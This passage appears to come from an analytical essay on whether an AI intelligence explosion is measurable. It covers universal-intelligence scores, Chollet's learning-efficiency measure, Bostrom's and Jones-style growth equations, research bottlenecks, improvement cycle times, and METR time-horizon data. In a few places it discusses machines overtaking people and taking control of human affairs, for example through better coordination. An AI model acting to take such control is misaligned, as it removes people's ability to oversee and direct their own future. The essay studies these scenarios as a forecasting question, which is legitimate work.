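Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, a situation that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate, and each extra bit in K halves an environment's weight.

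These weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer can run exactly, has the highest possible score. A system that scores more than 0.1 can't become ten times as intelligent on this measure, because it would need a score above 1.

The ratio between two agents' scores can be a poor guide to the difference in what they can do. Suppose there are only three tasks, whose shortest programs are one, two and three bits long, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that performs perfectly on the simplest task and gets nothing on the others scores 0.5. An agent that performs perfectly on all three scores 0.875, only 1.75 times as much, even though it can do two tasks that the first agent can't do at all.

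Nobody knows where humans fall on the real scale. No general procedure can compute K, and its value depends on the programming language, so changing the language changes the weights. Hutter doubts that people are close to the maximum but says he can't rule it out.

Hutter takes the ceiling seriously as an objection because, at face value, it makes an intelligence explosion impossible. Rescaling a score I to 1/(1 − I) would remove the ceiling, but he thinks this would produce a mathematical singularity without a real explosion. He also suggests that a tiny lead in score might decide which agent survives or gains power, as a split second decides a race, though he calls the analogy weak. If he is right about tiny leads, machines could overtake people and take control of human affairs without leading by orders of magnitude.

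Thorstad mentions Chollet's definition of intelligence, the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, as one that proponents could use. Leaving out the weights and averages, Chollet's formula for each task is roughly:

intelligence = difficulty of generalizing / (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is what the system has before it starts learning, and the difficulty of generalizing reflects how far the task goes beyond what the system practised on. Chollet defines these quantities using information theory, so a factor of ten has a meaning in principle.

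The effect of a tenfold improvement in learning depends on the system's starting point. Suppose a system begins with 1 unit of relevant knowledge and needs 999 units of experience. If its designers cut the experience it needs to a tenth, its score rises almost tenfold. If it begins with 90 units of knowledge and needs 10 of experience, the same cut raises its score by about 10 percent. Chollet discounts built-in knowledge because he wants to measure learning rather than what a system already knows.

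The hypothesis, however, is about what machines can do. A system that had learned nearly every intellectual skill from an enormous amount of data would score poorly on Chollet's measure, but it could still design its successors and change the course of history. Proponents who use the measure would have to show that efficient learning leads to those results. Thorstad adds that one could test learning efficiency with Chollet's collection of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, but the share of puzzles solved can't exceed 100 percent, so it can't rise by several orders of magnitude either.

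### From mice to people to machines

Chalmers defines AI++ as a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Suppose the mouse scores 1 on some scale and the person scores 100. The difference is 99 points, so AI++ would start at 199, about twice the human score. If Chalmers meant equal ratios, AI++ would start at 10,000, a hundred times the human score.

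His example of a factor of a hundred fits the second reading, but he adds that a hundredfold increase on the chosen scale must amount to something people could reasonably call superintelligence. He also accepts that his argument will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, so he limits it to measures that agree well enough with intuition. But intuition helps little with the numbers. Most people would say that a person is far more intelligent than a mouse, but few would have a view on whether the factor is a hundred or a million.

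Neuron count is one proposed measure of intelligence. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues estimated that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a mouse brain about 71 million, a ratio of roughly 1,200. They also counted 257 billion in the brain of an African elephant, about three times the human figure. Most of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, and its cerebral cortex has only about a third as many as a human's. Someone could count only the neurons in the cortex, but they would be doing so because they already believed that humans are more intelligent than elephants.

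The comparison with mice shows that an increase of three orders of magnitude in the brain's components can come with new kinds of ability, since no number of mice could prove a theorem. It doesn't show that humans are 1,200 times as intelligent as mice, or that another thousandfold increase would produce a similar gap. The brains also differ in structure, so the number of neurons may not explain the whole difference.

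In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against linear models of intelligence, which would place mice, people and machines on a single scale. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some domains with subhuman abilities in others. This is a good objection to Chalmers's definition, which requires placing such a system a certain distance past humans. It has less force against Good's machine, which has no such subhuman abilities.

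### Research labour instead of intelligence

The commenter on *Summary* who preferred economic arguments proposed counting effective intellectual labour instead of intelligence. The natural unit is the researcher-year. If an AI system does work that would take one human researcher a thousand years, it has supplied a thousand researcher-years.

This restatement gives "ten times" a clear meaning, because the amount of work done has a true zero. It also doesn't require the machines to become more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by at least a factor of four each year. If that continues, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years. The same budget would then buy a million times as much work from a system that had not improved.

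Several defenders of the hypothesis describe it in similar terms. Forethought writes that AI could drive a century of technological progress in just a few years. If that means three to five years, progress would be 20 to 33 times as fast, or about one and a half orders of magnitude. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson likewise define the hypothesis in terms of a period of rapid technological progress. They argue that a weak version is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for AI safety. The labour framing is not entirely new either. In *New report*, the post announcing his 2013 report, Yudkowsky described an AI's thinking as "cognitive labor" that one can invest in producing faster brains or better designs.

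But changing the quantity gives up part of what Good claimed. A billion competent researchers could transform the economy without leaving human intelligence far behind, and people might understand everything the researchers did. Proponents would then need a separate argument that humans would lose control of their future, for example because the systems could coordinate better than people.

Researcher-years also cannot measure work that no group of humans could do in any length of time, which is the kind of work that claims about quality superintelligence concern. For work humans can do, the number of people a system could replace depends on the task. It might replace a thousand at writing code but none at choosing which problem to study.

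More research labour doesn't guarantee faster progress either. Thorstad cites an economic study of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The study found that sustaining this pace took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. The commenter suggested that the supply of AI labour could grow faster than the difficulty of the research, but testing that requires growth equations.

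### Any capacity that feeds on itself

The formal version of Chalmers's argument about G, the self-amplifying ability, and H, the ability people care about, still relies on ratios, even though the argument seems to escape Thorstad's demands by not mentioning intelligence. The formal version assigns a positive number to every system's level of G. If one system has twice as much G as another, it must be able to create systems with at least twice as much G as those the other can create.

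If G rises 1, 2, 4, 8 over successive generations, with each machine building the next, the condition holds. If the same machines are instead scored 1, 2, 3, 4, the condition fails, because the second machine has twice the score of the first, but the best machine it can build has only 1.5 times the score of the best machine the first can build. Only the scores have changed, not the machines, so anyone who uses the argument still has to say what G counts. Programming ability has no obvious unit, although the time a system needs to write a given program could provide one.

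The condition on H is much looser. A large enough increase in G must always bring some increase in H, but Chalmers sets no minimum rate. Suppose H rises by one point for each thousandfold increase in transistors. The 33-million-fold increase since 1972 would then have added only about two and a half points. H would rise without limit if G did, but physics limits G, so H might never rise much. Supporting the argument requires evidence of how much H rises with each tenfold increase in G.

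Defining G as the ability to design AI systems does help with another of Thorstad's objections. He points out that Turing was far better at designing intelligent systems than many more intelligent people of his time. Under this definition, a proponent doesn't have to show that intelligence leads to design ability. Thorstad also doubts that the systems Turing designed had any design ability at all. Some later systems clearly have a little, since Genewein and colleagues cite AI that found faster ways to multiply matrices and improved the circuits of production chips. It is still unclear whether that ability grows in proportion from one generation to the next.

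### The quantities compared

A factor of ten is clearest for speed, number of copies and labour, but these quantities are the least informative about how well a machine thinks. The measures closest to intelligence either have a ceiling or depend on a choice nobody has settled.

| Quantity | Does "ten times" have a meaning? | What it buys | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors or effective compute | Yes | Larger, faster or more numerous systems | A known rate of exchange between computing and capability |
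| Thinking speed | Yes | Ten years of thought in one year | Faster experiments, and any gain in quality |
| Number of copies | Yes | Ten times as many attempts or parallel projects | Evidence on how well the work of many copies adds up |
| Rate of discovery (Loosemore and Goertzel) | Yes, for discoveries humans would also make | Ten years of science in one year, if experiments keep up | A way to count discoveries beyond human reach |
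| Optimization power divided by resources | Yes, after choosing the resource | The same result for a tenth of the resources | A link between efficiency and how much a system can achieve |
| Universal intelligence | Yes, after choosing a programming language, but impossible from scores above 0.1 | More reward, mostly on simple tasks | A way to compute scores, including the human one |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | In principle | Less knowledge or experience needed to learn a skill | A link between learning efficiency and what a system can do |
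| Distance from mouse to human | No, it compares distances | A picture of a very large gap | A scale that covers mice, people and machines |
| Number of neurons | Yes, as a count | Sometimes new kinds of ability | A link to intelligence that elephants don't break, and a counterpart in machines |
| Effective research labour | Yes, for work humans can do | Ten times the research effort | Proof that progress keeps pace with effort, and that people lose control |
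| Self-amplifying capacity G | Only after choosing a unit | At least ten times the capacity to create systems with G | A measured G, and the amount of H that each factor of ten brings |

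## What mathematical models of self-improvement show

Researchers can model self-improvement using a quantity with a clear unit, such as research labour or a score for design ability. Whether that quantity explodes depends on how much each gain helps to produce the next one. Researchers write this dependence as an equation and calculate the growth that follows. The model can show how much of an argument depends on one assumption, but not whether the equation describes real AI systems.

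### The proportionality thesis

Under the proportionality thesis, a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designer can design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and each successor can do the same. Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. If the gain halves with each generation, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting level. Both series begin with a 10 percent gain, so we can't tell from one generation which series we are in.

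Thorstad objects to using Turing's computer as evidence that small differences in ability lead to large differences in what people design. It is a single observation, and it comes from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. A sceptic can agree that returns were high in the 1940s and still doubt the thesis, which has to hold through a long process of self-improvement.

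Thorstad also objects that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, in which Turing surpassed people more intelligent than himself. The argument could be about design ability instead, but the example would then require Turing to be only slightly better at design than the average person. As Thorstad says, the computer is a reason to think he was far better.

The example therefore gives the thesis little support, though the objections don't show that it is false. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for some class of systems that people can build, and only until those systems reach superintelligence. His fallback is that if returns diminish but hardware keeps getting faster, a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion. A machine 21 percent more intelligent than its designers and a thousand times as fast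 would be a formidable researcher, at least on problems that don't require waiting for experiments.

### Bostrom's equation

The proportionality thesis leaves out time. Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence* includes it:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power here means the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving the system. (Yudkowsky's measure in bits has the same name but is a different quantity.) Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. The explosive version of the model takes three steps:

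1. People contribute a constant effort c, and the system contributes effort equal to its own intelligence I. Optimization power is then c + I.
2. Recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, in proportion to 1/I. Write it as 1/(kI), where k is a constant.
3. Dividing one by the other gives dI/dt = kI(c + I), where dI/dt is the rate at which I changes.

Set c and the starting value of I to 1, so that people and the system begin by contributing equally. Then choose k so that people working alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, which makes k equal to ln 2 / 18 per month. The solution, with t in months, is:

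I(t) = 2^(t/18) / (2 − 2^(t/18))

Intelligence doubles in about 7.5 months. It passes a thousand times its starting level less than a day before the 18-month mark, when the denominator reaches zero and I becomes infinite.

To see which assumption produces the explosion, one can change them separately while keeping the same recalcitrance at the start.

| Who does the design work | Recalcitrance as I rises | First doubling | Thousandfold increase |
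|---|---|---|---|
| People only | Falls as 1/I | 18 months | 15 years |
| People and the system | Constant | 10.5 months | 13.5 years |
| People and the system | Falls as 1/I | 7.5 months | Just under 18 months |
| People and the system | Rises in proportion to I | 15 months | About 2,100 years |

Growth approaches an exponential when there is self-improvement at constant recalcitrance, or when recalcitrance falls without self-improvement. It is hyperbolic only when self-improvement and falling recalcitrance are combined. The time to the first doubling is a poor predictor of later growth. Across the last three rows, it differs by a factor of two, while the time to a thousandfold increase differs by a factor of more than a thousand.

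Bostrom appeals to history to justify the assumption that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. He supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he says is about the rate of Moore's law combined with better software. Each doubling adds more capacity than the last for the same effort, so the effort needed per unit of capacity must be falling as 1/I.

Thorstad replies that Bostrom has misread the history. He argues that intelligence has grown much more slowly than hardware, and that the research effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 instead of staying constant. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, and that Bostrom's own equation would therefore not give even exponential growth.

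The eighteenfold rise is a weaker objection than he suggests, because it measures the effort needed to double the transistor count, whereas Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one unit. If transistor counts doubled every two years, a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. This decline is slower than 1/I, but if recalcitrance falls at this rate in Bostrom's equation, I still reaches infinity, after about 23 months instead of 18.

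Thorstad's point about intelligence is the stronger one. Suppose each doubling of the transistor count adds one point of intelligence. The effort needed to add a point then rose eighteenfold, and if that trend continues, the equation gives a brief acceleration followed by ever slower growth. The same history supports an explosion on a different scale of intelligence, so Bostrom needs a reason to prefer that scale.

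### When each improvement is harder than the last

Economists usually write this kind of feedback more generally:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the level of the technology, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly the current level affects further progress. If r is 1, growth is exponential. The table is based on a first doubling that takes a year.

| r | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take | Infinity |
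|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer than the last | 20 years | Never |
| 1 | As long as the last | 10 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 13% less time than the last | 5.8 years | After 7.7 years |

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for where such an r might come from. In the notation that Ord uses, it is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress. β is greater than zero and represents the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If L is fixed, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises, so growth is slower than exponential. Jones thought technology had still grown exponentially because the number of researchers had grown with the population.

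AI could supply the researchers instead. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study this possibility in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* As Ord describes their approach, they suppose that AI can do research as well as people, and let A stand for its computational efficiency. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so research labour is L = C × A, where C is the amount of computing hardware. When this is substituted into Jones's equation, the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β, so growth is hyperbolic if λ is greater than β.

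Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. When efficiency doubles, new ideas become harder to find, which on its own would cut the growth rate by 24 percent. But the workforce also doubles, which on its own would raise the growth rate by 52 percent. Together these effects raise it by about 15 percent, so progress accelerates even though each improvement is harder than the last. A 59 percent increase in the laboratory's workforce would have been enough to keep the growth rate steady.

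With the two numbers swapped, each doubling supplies twice as many researchers, but keeping growth steady takes 2.8 times as many, so growth slows. Whether an explosion occurs therefore depends on whether the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the workforce. Evidence that ideas get harder to find does not by itself rule out an explosion, though sceptics often treat it as if it did.

A feedback loop alone isn't enough for an explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which have long powered the tools that engineers use to design better chips. When λ is below β, the loop exists but is too weak to produce an explosion.

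"Fizzle" can also mean something more severe. Under Jones's equation, A still eventually passes every level when the loop is weak, but each doubling takes longer than the last. In the fizzle that Yudkowsky describes, an AI improves itself and then practically stops, because investing work w in self-improvement returns only the logarithm of w. If w is 1,000, the return is about 6.908 (using natural logarithms). Adding that return to the original 1,000 and reinvesting raises the return to about 6.915, and another round changes it by less than a hundred-thousandth.

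### Other loops, and slower ones

The simple version holds hardware fixed. Davidson and colleagues add other research sectors, which benefit from one another's discoveries, and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback overcomes diminishing returns. In their simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research plus 5 percent automation in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This shows that modest help from the rest of the economy can matter, but calibrating the simulation to recent trends can't show that those trends would continue.

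Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that a feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress alone at roughly 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. These are judgments, explained qualitatively and based partly on then-forthcoming mathematical work. Trammell and Korinek's review of economic models of advanced AI gives the ranking some support. They found that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise economic growth. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not produce it alone.

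The loop most likely to sustain acceleration is therefore also one of the slowest. Increasing the supply of chips requires new factories, while improving software does not. The 80 percent figure applies to the slower loop, so it is not the probability of a takeoff in weeks, which assumes the speed of the software loop.

### A labour explosion

Ord points out that if A measures efficiency, a model in which A explodes describes a labour explosion, not an intelligence explosion. The same chips do the work of more and more researchers, who may be no more intelligent than the first ones. He treats this as something of a lower bound, because an AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent and would presumably choose the better mix of the two. But he still thinks nobody has modelled growth in intelligence itself.

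The lower bound assumes that AI has already reached the level of a good researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to models that count all research in the same units. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Enough copies of a weak system could likewise replace a strong one, which seems implausible for the hardest parts of research.

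Unlimited labour also would not necessarily produce every kind of ability. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check. On other problems, performance might level off however much computing power the system gets. Efficiency could then go to infinity in the model while the AI stayed worse than people at some intellectual work.

### Bottlenecks

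The equations so far treat research as one activity. Real research has many parts, and AI may speed up some of them much more than others. Thorstad takes the basic argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If AI speeds up a share p of a process by a factor of s, and leaves the rest alone, the whole process speeds up by:

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

With p at nine-tenths, the result stays below ten however large s becomes. This is the same limit as for the project with nine months of thinking and one month of waiting. (The nine-tenths has to be a share of the time the process takes. A single slow step among ten could account for most of the time.)

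Thorstad infers that a fast and sustained explosion requires overcoming every major bottleneck. This is a good argument against unlimited acceleration with a fixed set of bottlenecks, but a much weaker one against the overtaking claim, because a limit on the speed of research doesn't limit how far research gets. At ten times the present speed, ten years would produce as much research as a century at today's speed.

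Replies based on recent models concern the two numbers in the argument. One is the tenth of the work that AI can't do, which may shrink. If it falls to a hundredth, the limit rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

The other is the limit itself, because the tenfold figure assumes that more work on one task never makes up for too little work on another. Tadepalli allows for partial substitution, which a number σ between 0 and 1 measures. If people must still do a share h of the tasks, and AI labour for the rest is unlimited, research output can exceed what people alone produce by at most a factor of:

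(1/h)^(1/(1−σ))

When h is a tenth and σ is 0, this gives the familiar limit of ten. The limit rises to 27 if σ is 0.3, and to about 370 if σ is 0.61, the value in Tadepalli's calibration. The bottleneck exists in all three cases, but whether it stops an explosion early depends on σ, which nobody knows precisely.

Automating more tasks is not enough by itself either, as Tadepalli shows. If a laboratory's chips supply nine times as much research labour as its human staff, total output can't exceed ten times the human level even if AI can do every task. Automating further tasks only spreads the same AI labour more thinly. An explosion with fixed hardware and staff therefore requires fast enough progress in both AI efficiency and the automation of the remaining tasks, and extra progress in one can't compensate for too little in the other.

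Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return. The efficiency return is the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles when total past research doubles, after allowing for duplicated work. The capability return is the number of times the bottleneck limit doubles. Both must exceed 1. The estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). In simulations that draw the uncertain inputs at random, an explosion follows in 49 percent of cases. Efficiency has the lower return in 80 percent of them, which is surprising because so much of the argument about bottlenecks concerns tasks that AI can't do.

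The 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs automated researchers and leaves out what is needed to train new systems and run experiments. A laboratory could have a million excellent automated researchers waiting to use the same chips. Many of the researchers who doubted explosive growth in the 2025 interviews gave limited computing power as a reason, and this model can't be used to rebut them.

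The most direct reply is that AI can pay for more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an economic loop in which higher output finances more computing power and data collection, which could ease both bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues include a similar loop. But Tadepalli holds the stock of chips fixed because it is unlikely to respond much over the short periods in which people fear a software explosion. The reply therefore works better for an explosion that takes years than for one that takes months.

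### The time each cycle takes

Hyperbolic models also implicitly assume that improvement is continuous, an assumption Ord examined in August 2026. In their differential equations, every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. Real AI systems improve in steps, because someone has to design a new system, train it and put it to work before it can contribute to its successor.

A model that reaches infinity when improvement is continuous can stay finite when improvement comes in steps. If dA/dt = A², with A equal to 1 at the start and time in years, A reaches infinity after one year. If the same improvement arrives once a year instead, each new value is A + A², and the series runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. The percentage growth rises every year, so growth is super-exponential, but A is finite at every date because only a finite number of finite steps have occurred by then.

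Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. His theorem says that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many cycles
- the gains in A add up to more than any finite amount

Solomonoff's example, in which each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last, meets both. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, half a year and so on, for a total of 4 years, and speed passes every finite level before the 4 years are over.

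The generation time must shrink fast enough that the total time stays finite. If the cycles take 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, a thousand cycles take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14.4. These times shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many cycles have finished, and no growth in A per cycle can make up for that. If the times do shrink fast enough, adding just one unit to A per cycle is sufficient.

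Ord thinks generation times almost certainly have a minimum. Some loops are very short. For example, an AI may be able to rewrite the software tools around it in seconds. But these loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research and would probably run out of improvements soon. Better training methods take months to develop and use, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

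A minimum cycle time rules out a singularity, but it may do little to reassure anyone. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no cycle can take less than a month. The first five doublings take just under four years and make the computers 32 times as fast. After that, growth is exponential, with speed doubling every month, and one year later the computers are about 131,000 times as fast as at the start.

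From this, Ord sketches a path in which progress is exponential while people do the research, then super-exponential as AI takes over and the generation time falls. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but much faster, until A approaches some limit and levels off. If he is right, the super-exponential claim could be true for a while. The number of orders of magnitude gained in that time would depend on how far the generation time could fall and how much A gained in each cycle.

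Continuous models also allow growth that is faster than exponential but has no singularity. If dA/dt = A log(A), A grows super-exponentially but never reaches infinity at a finite date. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred this equation because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Such growth occurs in only a narrow range of continuous models, but it becomes the default once improvement cycles take time.

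### What past returns cannot show

Ord shows that finding r above or below 1 over the past few years would not settle whether growth is singular, because that depends on the returns at every level that A has yet to reach. Suppose that r is 1.2 until A has grown a thousandfold, and 0.8 from then on. The data for the thousandfold increase would look exactly like the start of a hyperbola, but no singularity would follow. Low returns today could likewise give way to high returns later, for instance once AI can do a task that people had been doing slowly.

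A modeller has to assume the form of the equation to forecast from past returns. Tadepalli, for example, assumes that the effects of better technology on efficiency and capability stay constant in percentage terms at every level. Under that assumption, sustained acceleration and reaching infinity at a finite date are equivalent in the model. They are not equivalent in a model with a minimum generation time, so the 49 percent is better evidence of acceleration than of a singularity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls acceleration without growth in outside inputs "self-sustaining acceleration" and reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

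Ord still counts a measured r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and an r below 1 as some evidence against. But when r is close to 1, no measure of AI progress is precise enough to show which side it is on. If the first doubling takes a year, an r of 1.01 leads to infinity after about 145 years, while an r of 0.99 never does. Yet the first ten doublings take 9.7 years in one case and 10.3 in the other, a difference that would hardly matter to anyone living through them.

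Mathematical models are better at exposing bad inferences than at making forecasts. They show, for example, that neither "better machines design better machines" nor "ideas are getting harder to find" is enough to determine whether growth accelerates, and that a rising growth rate doesn't imply a singularity. The models also identify quantities worth measuring, such as how fast AI software becomes more efficient and how fast AI takes over research tasks. Ord adds the generation time, and suggests that governments could require the leading laboratories to report it.

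## What measurements of AI systems show

Programs played chess and forecast the weather long before any could help with AI research, and decades of records show what they gained from more computing power. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected such records for five fields. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance, on the scale specialists normally use, rose roughly linearly.

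| Field | Gain per tenfold increase in computing power | Data points | Variation explained by computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 22 | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100 | 5 | 87% |
| Oil exploration | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 33 | 85% |

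The evidence is weakest for the last two rows, protein folding and oil. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers on protein folding and could extract computing figures for only five systems. For oil, they planned to compare four companies but kept only BP, because the others had too few data points or data they didn't trust. They also had to remove a downward trend, since drilling gets harder as the easy sites run out.

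Thorstad uses these results to argue that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. He infers that exponential growth in intelligence would require super-exponential growth in computing power.

The inference doesn't hold for chess. Elo ratings are logarithms of odds, so the 242 points gained from ten times the computing power multiply the odds of winning by only about four. Multiplying the odds by ten takes about 45 times the computing power. On this scale too, performance grows more slowly than computing power, as Thorstad says. But it still grew exponentially, without super-exponential growth in computing power. Chess programs used 38 percent more computing power each year on average, and their odds against a fixed opponent improved by about 24 percent a year.

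The other three scales have limits. A protein score can't exceed 100, a drilling success rate can't exceed 100 percent, and a forecast error can't fall below zero. No program, however intelligent, could have improved exponentially on them for long, so the straight lines in those fields are weak evidence about intelligence.

Steady gains can also be enough to overtake people. Chess programs started at a novice's level in 1957 and gained fewer than 40 Elo points a year on average. By July 2021 the best program, Stockfish 13, was rated 3,547, which was 665 points above the highest rating any human had reached. The overtaking claim, if limited to chess, would have come true without any acceleration in the ratings, although it would have taken decades rather than years.

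### The length of task an AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has supplied a candidate for the exponentially growing measure that Thorstad asked his opponents to name. Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed to express an AI system's ability as the length of task it can complete, where the length is the time a skilled human needs. They called this the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

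1. METR pays professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead.
2. The AI system attempts each task six times. METR scores most attempts automatically and checks for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the system's chance of success at each task length.
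4. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish the same tasks several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and a system does much better on some than on others. When METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

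METR's human testers are skilled but don't know the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone already familiar with the code might need much less time.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5 on two scales

The Epoch Capabilities Index is another attempt to summarize progress in one number. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, calculates it by combining scores from many benchmarks. A statistical model estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each system is, which lets Epoch compare systems tested on different benchmarks.

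The table compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from March 2023 and GPT-5 from August 2025. The first row uses new estimates that METR (2026) published in January, after expanding its collection from 170 tasks to 228.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, enlarged task collection | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 210.5 minutes | 61 |
| Time horizon, original task collection | 5.4 minutes | 138 minutes | 132.6 minutes | 26 |
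| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 | 150.0 | 24.2 points | Undefined |

Ratios between index scores aren't meaningful because the index's zero is a convention. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the ranking of systems and the gaps between them would stay the same, but GPT-5's score would go from 19 percent above GPT-4's to 94 percent above it. One could try to turn index points into odds, as with Elo ratings, but the same gap in points would multiply the odds by a different factor on each benchmark, because scores rise more sharply with capability on some benchmarks than on others.

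Minutes have a true zero, so the factor of 61 is a real ratio, but it compares task lengths, not intelligence. The same software engineer can do a 3.5-minute task and a 214-minute task without being 61 times as intelligent during the second.

The ratio also depends heavily on which tasks METR chose. With the original collection, the ratio for the same two models was 26, less than half as large. Even with the enlarged collection, METR's 95 percent intervals run from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and from 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had affected its measurements, so the January figures aren't final either. I trust the claim that GPT-5 can do much longer software tasks than GPT-4, but I put little weight on the exact factor.

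Tenfold increases in time horizon are also not equal steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time people need. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the AI systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

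The 61-fold rise in the table is a factor of 8.6 up to 30 minutes multiplied by a factor of 7.1 beyond it. On Fithian's analysis, the rise to 30 minutes required little real improvement, and most of the improvement lies in the rise beyond it.

### How fast the time horizon grows

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. METR's later estimates also suggest faster growth. The last column shows how long a thousandfold increase would take if each pace continued.

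| Period covered | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged collection | Thousandfold increase at the newer figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 5.4 years |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 3.6 years |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 2.4 years |

(METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the newer figure for the whole period uses their old values.)

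Doubling times would shrink if growth were super-exponential, but also if it had switched once from an exponential trend to a faster exponential trend, and these data are too few to tell which happened. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbola. Fithian's result suggests another partial explanation. After the start of 2023, the best models crossed the easy stretch from 2 to 30 minutes, so their time horizons would have risen unusually fast in that period even if their underlying ability had improved steadily.

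The original tasks are now too short for the best systems. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. A thousand times GPT-4's time horizon would be about 58 hours, so these tasks couldn't confirm a rise of three orders of magnitude since GPT-4.

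Longer tasks would solve this problem, but they would not solve another. Ord points out that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system is perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR uses. If we assume, for simplicity, that a system is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human, then GPT-4's time horizon corresponds to an 82 percent chance of getting through each minute without one, and GPT-5's to a 99.7 percent chance. If the time horizon grew by a few more orders of magnitude, that chance would rise only from 99.7 percent to just under 100 percent.

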